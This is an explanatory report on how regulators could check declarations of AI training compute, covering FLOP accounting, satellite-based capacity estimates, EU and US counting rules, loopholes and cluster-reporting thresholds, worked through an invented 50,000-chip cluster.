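# When AI compute does not match its declaration: claims of inference, research, failed runs and idle chips

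## Declared compute, observed compute and the gap between them

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. It comes from specialized chips, which governments can track more easily than data or algorithms. Some laws attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and international agreements might go further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which organizations with thousands of AI chips would have to declare the chips they own and what they use them for.

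An operator, the company or state that runs the chips, declares how they were used, and a verifier, which may be a regulator, auditor or foreign government, checks the declaration. Their figures will eventually disagree. A verifier might find that a site could have done nearly eight times as much computation as the one training run its operator declared. This gap, or discrepancy, proves little on its own, because AI chips are also used to answer customers' questions and run researchers' experiments, and they sit idle some of the time. Both an honest operator and one hiding a training run would cite these reasons to explain the gap.

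This is still hypothetical at the international level, because no AI treaty in force as of early December 2026 requires anyone to declare chips or training runs. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, on November 9. It covers model evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower channels, but not declarations of compute. Neither the United States nor China signed it, though the two countries have their own talks. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither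 side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster so that they can share one job, and a data center is the building around one or more clusters. The FLOP, or floating-point operation, is the unit for the amount of computing work. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with fractions. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second.

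A language model consists largely of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine its output. Training changes them. The chips run text through the model (the forward pass), measure how far off its prediction was, and work back through the model to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Inference means running a model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it needs only the forward pass. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that the forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The backward pass takes twice that, so training takes about six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

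Training and inference run on the same chips and use mostly the same arithmetic. Modern training methods also include a lot of inference, so people disagree about which computation counts toward a model's total.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as an occasional proxy for risk, and cites the European Union's AI Act and the American Executive Order 14110 as rules that focus on it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

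Rules use compute as a proxy for capability because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. The computation also needs chips, which sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity and algorithms would be worse things to count, since electricity has so many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. A verifier has to do the same accounting whatever threshold the rule sets.

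### From chip-hours to FLOP

Multiplying four quantities gives the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on the chip's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that maximum that goes into useful computation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50%. In its worked example, iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilization, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

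Even a chip's peak speed can be ambiguous. It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, and manufacturers tend to publish the more favorable figure. The H100 data sheet lists 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. As far as is publicly known, most large training runs do not use sparsity, so Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind its directory of data centers, halves the figure. If a declaration form asked only for "peak FLOP per second", two honest operators with the same chips could give answers that differ by a factor of two.

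Now take an invented cluster. It has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a verifier observes it for 90 days. This makes 108 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip available for one hour, whether or not it is working. At 40% utilization a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP:

10^15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

The whole cluster could then do about 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP in the 90 days. If the rule requires a declaration for any model that takes 10^26 FLOP or more to train, the cluster would reach that threshold after 69.4 million chip-hours, a little under two thirds of its total for the period.

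All the numbers are invented, though not unrealistic, and they assume that the 40% rate applies to every kind of work on the cluster. That is a real simplification, because inference and small experiments run at different rates, and an operator and a verifier could disagree at length about the right figure. Epoch AI's range for training is 30% to 50%, which would put the cluster's capacity between 1.17 × 10^26 and 1.94 × 10^26 FLOP.

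### How an outsider estimates capacity

The best way to learn the number of chips is to count them on site. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who would do this and then leave security cameras so that no one could move chips elsewhere unnoticed. Without such access, a verifier has to work from outside, where the main clue is heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and at a large site the cooling equipment is usually outdoors or on the roof.

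Epoch AI starts with a satellite image sharp enough to show the individual fans on a cooling unit. It enters the type of unit, the number of fans and their diameter into a statistical model, which estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI then multiplies this by the number of units and allows for heat from other equipment to estimate the IT power, the electricity that goes to computers rather than to cooling and lighting. It divides the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the power for the server and other computing equipment, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's peak speed to get the site's maximum speed. If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from records of which company bought which chips and when.

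If the invented cluster's chips drew as much power as H100s, each would need about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and the cluster's IT power would be about 73 megawatts. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so this one would draw around 95 megawatts, about as much as 95,000 American homes. That is near the lower limit of what outsiders can easily spot. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts more often escape notice, and it estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

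The method can work very well. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document implies almost exactly the same number. But Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

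Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the invented cluster of 50,000 chips, an error of that size would put the estimate between 36,000 and 70,000 chips, and the capacity between 1.1 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the threshold, so the verifier would still know to look more closely at the site. The cooling data allow an error of a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen one that large in practice. Such an error could lower the estimate to 0.78 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the cluster would drop off the list.

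Images are useful for catching false statements about things that stand outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two cases. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

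A training run leaves no visible trace comparable to the construction of a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists finds satellite images much better suited to following construction than to following what happens afterwards, when the only visible signs of activity may be cars in the parking lot, which show that staff are probably there. The images also don't settle who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents of compute and 237 megawatts of IT power for that site, but it marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

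An estimate of capacity is therefore an upper limit on training at a given utilization. It gives the compute of a training run that kept every chip at the site busy for the whole period. The actual amount of training may be anywhere from zero to that limit. At 100% utilization, which is unattainable, the invented cluster would reach 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without another state's help, a state can learn the broad shape of the other's investment in compute and power but no reliable detail about its computations. They judge that rules on data center computations could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

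### Two different checks

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's job in two. The first part is to check that the declared uses comply with the rules. The verifier must confirm that the operator did what it declared and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test. The second part is to check that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for the chips in known clusters and looking for clusters that nobody declared. If all these checks succeed, no large-scale violation can have taken place. An operator intent on cheating will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the others does not make up for it.

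Baker and colleagues count a use of compute as large-scale if it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and the hypothetical cluster easily qualifies. Its discrepancy falls under accounting for known clusters, because the verifier knows where the chips are but the declaration covers only some of their time.

If the operator answers that those chips were doing inference, that answer is a new declaration, and the verifier has to check it too. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a verifier may need to confirm declared training, declared inference and declared uses unrelated to AI. Idle time fits none of these categories, because the operator is claiming that there was no computation to examine.

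Scher and Thiergart describe how the accounting could end. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the operator then argues that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying work. The approach is convenient for both sides, though, because the verifier need not confirm every entry.

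### The operator's account of the invented cluster

The operator of the invented cluster declared one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. At 40% utilization, this run used 13.9 million chip-hours, which leaves 94.1 million unexplained. When the verifier asks about the unexplained hours, the operator gives the following account.

| Use, according to the operator | Chip-hours (millions) | Compute at 40% utilization (10^25 FLOP) |
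|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 13.9 | 2.00 |
| Inference | 50.0 | 7.20 |
| Research experiments | 14.0 | 2.02 |
| Scientific computing | 5.0 | 0.72 |
| A training run that failed | 10.0 | 1.44 |
| Idle | 15.1 | 2.17, had the chips been working |
| Total | 108.0 | 15.55 |

An exact match between the sum of the declared lines and the total is not evidence that the declaration is true, even though every line is plausible. The operator knows the total as well as the verifier does and can make any account add up to it.

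The arithmetic does show how much of the operator's account would have to be false for the operator to have broken the rule, which could have happened in two ways. The operator could have trained a separate, undeclared model past the threshold, which would take 69.4 million of the 94.1 million chip-hours. To rule this out, the verifier has to confirm more than 24.7 million chip-hours of the account. Or the operator could have kept training the declared model and reported only the first part. That would take only another 55.5 million chip-hours, because the declared 13.9 million already count toward the threshold, so the verifier would have to confirm more than 38.6 million to rule it out.

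These figures assume that the operator has no hidden chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could combine a small violation in a known cluster with another small one in a hidden cluster, and suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check. Halving would reduce the unconfirmed chip-hours that the verifier could tolerate in the search for a separate model from 69.4 million to 34.7 million.

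The inference claim matters most. Research, scientific computing, the failed run and idle time total 44.1 million chip-hours, too few for either kind of violation, so an operator who crossed the threshold must have misdescribed at least some of the inference. A false inference claim would not be enough by itself if the chips ran at 40% utilization. Even if all 50 million inference chip-hours had gone into the declared model, its total would be 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of 10^26. If the chips had trained at 50% utilization during those hours, however, the model would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the false inference claim alone would have hidden the violation.

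## Which computation counts toward a training threshold

The rule for the invented cluster applies to any model that takes 10^26 FLOP or more to train, but it does not define "train". An operator could count only the computation that changed the model's parameters. Adding the computation used to produce the training data, run earlier experiments and make failed attempts could make the total on this cluster five times as large. A model's cumulative training compute is the total that a rule attributes to it, and the counting rule determines what that total includes.

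### The legal definitions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed definition. Article 51(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in that total the computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It names pre-training (the first and usually largest stage, when a language model learns from a huge body of text), synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training data) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data).

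A verifier can measure what chips did more easily than what their owner intended. The European Commission (2025) gave a more practical test in its July guidelines for providers, the companies that put models on the EU market. A provider should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular anything that directly contributed to changes in the parameters. It need not count the compute for:

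- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), if they only diagnose problems
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments in data generation
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the output of an existing one
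- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

The chips perform computation in all these cases, so even an honest declaration can be lower than a verifier's measurement of the same site.

The guidelines also require a provider's estimate to be accurate only to within 30%, in the provider's own best judgment, though the provider must document its assumptions. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model exactly at the threshold could be declared at 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

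American rules are much shorter. Executive Order 14110 covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations and left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it was unclear whether even fine-tuning counted. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same figure. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". As enacted, it does not mention synthetic data, experiments or abandoned runs.

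The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but seems to have left the threshold unchanged, since a later copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10^25. The threshold may yet change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for that year. However, Bertuzzi reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

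### Counting by default

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a counting rule for the AI Act in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. Under this rule, all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters counts, unless there is a clear reason to exempt it. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it directly updates those parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model because they depend on its current state.

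Whether to count the computation that produces training inputs matters because parameter updates can be a tiny part of the total. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count the practice games because the games reflected how the system played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another system.

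Counting by default still exempts a lot of computation. The study leaves out data preparation, the training of auxiliary models, the generation of reusable synthetic data, discarded branches and failed experiments. It argues that this work either does not contribute to the final parameters or produces something other developers could use just as well.

Reusability is a hard test to apply, though. One of the study's own cases is Tülu 405B, a language model that the research institute AllenAI trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of those answers came from other models and some from an earlier version of Tülu itself. Erben and colleagues class all of them as reusable, so the computation that generated them doesn't count. They do count the computation used to calculate how probable each answer was according to the earlier version, since these probabilities are no use to any other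 model. The amounts were trivial here, with about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the counted part of this training stage, against 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. They would not be trivial with large-scale reinforcement learning. An operator that generated answers and trained on them in a continuous loop would have to count everything, but one that stored a huge batch of answers and trained on them a week later could argue that they were reusable data and that generating them didn't count.

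To reduce bookkeeping, Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor operations untracked if together they use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Ordinary estimation methods already disagree by about that much. But a model with a true total of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP could then be reported as using about 10^26.

The study calls for two estimates of the total computation, one from the hardware and one from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. In a sample of 23 comparisons, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The main text combines them with a geometric mean and the annex with a harmonic mean, apparently by mistake. The inconsistency can matter near a threshold. For example, estimates of 1.19 × 10^26 and 0.85 × 10^26 have a geometric mean just over 10^26 and a harmonic mean just under it.

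The two estimates are more useful separately than averaged. The hardware estimate covers everything the chips did, including generating data, while the parameter-based formula covers only training on that data. A large difference between them would give a verifier a good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

### Data that models generate

The Commission's guidelines and the JRC study by Erben and colleagues disagree most clearly about synthetic data. Under the guidelines, a provider that trains on non-public synthetic data must count the computation used to generate it, including the computation spent on data it discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. The JRC study would count none of this computation if the data is reusable, though it acknowledges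 that Recital 111 explicitly names synthetic data generation. SB 53 and the executive order leave the question open.

Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a language model known for its heavy use of synthetic text, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

There are decent arguments for the exemption. An auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model wrote them, and a company that buys its data may not know how much computation went into it. Counting only in-house generation would therefore favor companies that buy their data. But for a verifier with access to a known cluster, the Commission's approach seems better, because the verifier can examine the chips that did the work, regardless of who might later reuse the results. The weakness of this approach is that it exempts public data,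 so on a literal reading, an operator could publish a dataset and subtract the computation that produced it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training then reinforces whatever led to high scores. Researchers call the attempts rollouts. Generating a rollout is inference in the usual sense, because the parameters don't change until afterward. The Commission's annex would cover rollouts under both its rule on private synthetic data and its general rule, although it does not name them. The JRC study counts them too, because they depend on the model's current state. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning without specifying which parts, but excluding rollouts would be strange because they may be most of the computation. The executive order did not address rollouts.

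Under both the guidelines and the JRC study, a student model trained by distillation does not inherit its teacher's training compute. The student's own training counts. The JRC study also counts the inference that the teacher performs to guide the student, and the guidelines suggest the same if the teacher's output is private. Excluding the teacher's training can leave out nearly all the compute behind a student's capabilities. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Including the teacher's training is also difficult, because a teacher with ten students would add its full compute to ten totals, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to divide it.

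### Models that build on earlier models

Developers usually keep training a model after they release it. The Commission considers it the same model from the start of its large pre-training run onward, and counts whatever the provider does to it later toward the same total. A new name or version number would not reset the count. An operator could argue that later training is excluded because Recital 111 refers only to work "prior to deployment", but every updated version has its own deployment. SB 53 also counts subsequent training. The executive order had no rule on this.

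According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original posed systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances. SB 53 is less clear. It counts the original run toward the total, but does not plainly settle whether a company that makes a small change to another developer's 10^26 FLOP model has itself produced a frontier model. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold for such cases at 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more of fine-tuning, at a cost of more than $10 million.

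Small pilot experiments before a large run are the easiest case. The Commission treats the large run as the start of a model's life, and both the guidelines and the JRC study exempt work that taught the developers something but did not become part of the model. Neither American text mentions pilots.

An abandoned run gets the same exemption until someone reuses its checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. If the operator starts a new run from that checkpoint, the guidelines count the earlier computation toward the new model's total, because they include the training of any existing parameters the model incorporates. Presumably this means only the computation up to the checkpoint, since the new model uses nothing from the rest of the abandoned run. SB 53 could cover the new run as a modification of a "preceding" model, but an operator might argue that an unfinished checkpoint was never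 a model.

If a developer merges the parameters of several separately trained models into a single set, Erben and colleagues suggest in the JRC study adding up the compute that went into each, counting any shared starting model only once. If the developer instead uses existing models as the starting parts of a larger one, as in some mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each input, they suggest counting only the largest single total. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined in this second way, would count as 10^25 FLOP, whereas the guidelines suggest 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could let a developer hide compute in many slightly smaller models, but they see no evidence that this would become common.

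### Pre-training compute as a weaker guide to capability

These distinctions mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so an operator could count only pre-training and still be roughly right. Erben and colleagues calculate that one form of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, later stages took about 20% of the compute.

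Compute spent on those later stages can have an outsized effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, scored 48%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. However, o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training does not explain the whole gain. In 2025 the compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

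A plain sum of FLOP therefore underrates models with a lot of this training. The sum is also easier to dispute now that more of it comes from rollouts, generated data and reward models. Even Epoch AI, a neutral observer, leaves synthetic data generation out of its published estimates, so a verifier could not compare them directly with a declaration under the Commission's guidelines.

Compute is still useful despite these problems, because a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where developers use the most compute. Erben and colleagues take a similar view and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

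### Four loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to make a model more capable without adding much to its counted compute. The simplest is to give a model below the threshold much more general training and call this fine-tuning. Under the AI Act, the extra compute probably counts anyway. For the United States, they proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether all at once or in installments.

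The figure comes from scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's compute and its prediction error. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so a developer needs an improvement of about 2% to be confident that it is real. According to the scaling law they use, that takes 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The calculation is sound for additional pre-training but much less convincing for reinforcement learning, since the training that produced o1 would probably have fallen below the 15% cutoff.

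Distillation is a form of model reuse in which a new model learns from an old one and needs far less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction at up to a factor of ten. They suggest that a regulator could either cover any model distilled from one above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The tenfold figure is rough. It mixes reductions in training compute with reductions in model size, and in the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

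They also consider a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. This may not keep the teacher outside the EU's AI Act. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models that never leave the company, and the Commission's guidelines treat some internal uses, such as in processes essential to a service for others, as placing a model on the market.

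In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger one. This saves 20 to 76% of the compute, depending on the method. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models or, to be cautious, cut it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The invented operator's declared run is the same size.

The remaining loophole is to use more computation on each answer instead of on training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute per request to between 100 and 1,000 times the usual efficient level can replace about 99% of the training compute. They propose converting the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and adding it to the model's total. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third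 of the EU threshold. He proposes that providers declare the maximum amount of reasoning that users can request per call. That seems more practical than a conversion, because the amount of training compute that extra inference can replace differs from task to task.

All these changes widen the rule, which makes it harder to enforce and brings in more harmless work. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves reject counting every instance of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Erben and colleagues want a high bar for including anything, since each extra category requires more monitoring. They also worry about discouraging useful techniques. For example, developers might avoid merging two models if the rule adds their compute together, because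 the merged model's capability doesn't rise to match.

The cost objection is strong against thresholds that vary with the technique, because a regulator would first have to find out how developers trained thousands of smaller models. It is weaker against counting rollouts and private synthetic data on a cluster of 50,000 chips. An operator of that size presumably has records of which jobs produced its training data. If it doesn't, the missing records are a more serious problem for the verifier than the counting rule.

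### The invented cluster under different rules

Suppose 35 million of the operator's 50 million inference chip-hours produced training data for the declared model. At 40% utilization, this took 5.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the model's total under different counting rules. The facts are the same throughout, except in any row where the operator reused the failed run's checkpoint.

| What the rule counts | Total (10^25 FLOP) |
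|---|---|
| Declared run only | 2.00 |
| Declared run and failed run, if its checkpoint was reused | 3.44 |
| Declared run, experiments and failed run | 5.46 |
| Declared run and generated data | 7.04 |
| Declared run, generated data and failed run, if its checkpoint was reused | 8.48 |
| Declared run, experiments, failed run and generated data | 10.50 |

The operator declared the first figure. The JRC study's rule would support it if the generated data was reusable and nothing from the failed run survived. The Commission's guidelines would also support it if the operator had published the data. If the data was private, the guidelines would give 7.04, or 8.48 if the operator also reused a checkpoint from the failed run. The JRC study would also give 7.04 if the data consisted of rollouts from the model in training. In that case, the study's 20% allowance might let the operator leave a reused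 failed run untracked, since the run's 1.44 is 17% of 8.48.

Only the broadest rule puts the model over 10^26 FLOP, and neither the Commission nor the JRC study supports a rule that broad. There is good reason for a narrower one, because the 14 million chip-hours of experiments may have informed several models, and adding them in full to each would count the same work several times. The advantage of the broadest rule is that the operator gains nothing by relabeling a training run as an experiment.

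Under the broadest rule, the total crosses the threshold once about 31.5 million inference chip-hours have gone into training data. The result also depends on utilization, and generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 20% utilization, the 35 million hours would yield only 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, and the broadest total would fall to about 8 × 10^25. If utilization were 50% for both the generated data and a reused failed run, the model would reach 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule alone.

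### Lawful readings, aggressive readings and false statements

An operator can lawfully arrive at a low total by leaving out only what the rule expressly exempts, such as the training of a reward model under the Commission's guidelines. A verifier who objects to that result should ask for the rule to be changed.

In an aggressive reading, the operator exploits a term that the rule leaves vague. It might exclude rollouts because the Commission's annex doesn't name them, or post a dataset on an obscure website so that the dataset counts as publicly accessible. It might describe a large training run as exploratory research and later find a use for the parameters. Some of these arguments would probably fail in court, but the operator can make them without misreporting any fact, especially if it discloses its assumptions.

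A false statement gets the facts wrong. Examples are a claim that chips were serving customers when they were generating rollouts, or that nobody reused a checkpoint when a later run started from it. The verifier needs evidence about what the chips did only when the dispute is over a false statement. Measurement can't settle a dispute over an aggressive reading, because that dispute is about what the rule means.

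The invented operator's entry of 50 million chip-hours for inference is true even if 35 million of them produced training data, because generating data is also inference. The operator can lawfully leave those hours out of its training total if the rule exempts generated data. If the rule counts computation that "contributed" to the model and doesn't mention generated data, leaving them out relies on an aggressive reading of the rule. A declaration form with a separate line for inference that produced training data would remove the ambiguity, because an entry of zero on that line would be false.

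## Rules based on what a cluster can do and rules based on its use

A capability-based rule requires an operator to declare a cluster because of what it could do, for example because its chips together are fast enough to train a very large model. A use-based rule requires a declaration because of what the operator did or plans to do with the cluster, such as training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The disputes over counting arise under use-based rules, where an operator can say that its chips were only doing inference, a claim that is irrelevant under a capability-based rule.

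### The case for each kind of rule

The argument for capability-based rules has two premises. The first is that a large training run needs many chips working together, so a list of every cluster above a certain speed should include every place where such a run could happen. The second is that a verifier can check a cluster's speed more easily than its purpose, because inspectors can count chips and trace cables, while an operator can switch the same chips from inference to training overnight. If both premises hold, the verifier can draw up the list without relying on what the operator says about its plans.

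The first premise is only roughly true. An operator can spread a run over several clusters that are each below the limit, or use one of them for longer. The second premise is weak because a chip has several speeds, and a loosely worded rule lets the operator choose among them. Even a perfect list only shows a verifier where to look. It helps with one of the two checks that Baker and colleagues describe, searching for undeclared uses, but not with the other, confirming declared ones.

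The usual objection to rules based on what a cluster can do is that they cover many harmless clusters, such as those that only run chatbots. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is and what the operator has to do. A quarterly form is a small burden for a company with 100,000 chips, but permanent inspectors would be a large one for a university with 20 chips.

The case for use-based rules is that the danger comes from particular models, and much of the work done on AI chips has nothing to do with them. Inspections cost money and can expose trade secrets, so rules should cover only work on those models. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a verifier can tell that work from the rest. Every explanation the invented operator gave challenges that assumption. If verifiers could reliably see what chips were doing, there would be little reason to have capability-based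 rules.

### How four rules divide the work

Executive Order 14110 had a rule based on use, which required companies to report their largest training runs, and a rule based on capability, which required them to report the existence, location and total computing power of any "potential large-scale computing cluster". The text in the Federal Register (2023) provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

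Those last three words are ambiguous. They might limit the rule to clusters intended for training, in which case a company could avoid reporting by calling its cluster an inference cluster. Or they might only specify which of a chip's speeds to count, since not all of them are usable for training. The second reading fits better, because the order required a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential" cluster, and the report did not have to include the cluster's use. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued for the first reading.

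In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed regular reporting under the order. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". "Without sparsity" describes how speed is measured, which suggests that "for AI training" does too, rather than how the cluster is used. The Bureau also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so no one could halve the figure by counting them as one.

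The proposal dropped the single-site condition, under which an operator with two linked data centers of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would have had nothing to report. But the Bureau also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would have gone from covered to exempt. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With thresholds that high, the complaint about harmless clusters is weak. President Trump revoked the underlying order four months after the proposal.

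The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, sets a far lower threshold in its draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cover any set of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The invented cluster is more than 3,000 times as large as the threshold.

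Under this draft, inspectors would watch clusters based on what the clusters can do, and operators would face limits on how they use them. States would have to move covered clusters into declared facilities and accept continuous verification on site. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and training above 10^24 would be illegal, so the invented operator's declared run would be 20 times over the limit. If inspectors could not confirm that the chips were free of prohibited work, the operator would have to turn them off. An unexplained discrepancy would therefore count against the operator, whereas under the American rules it would have had no automatic consequence.

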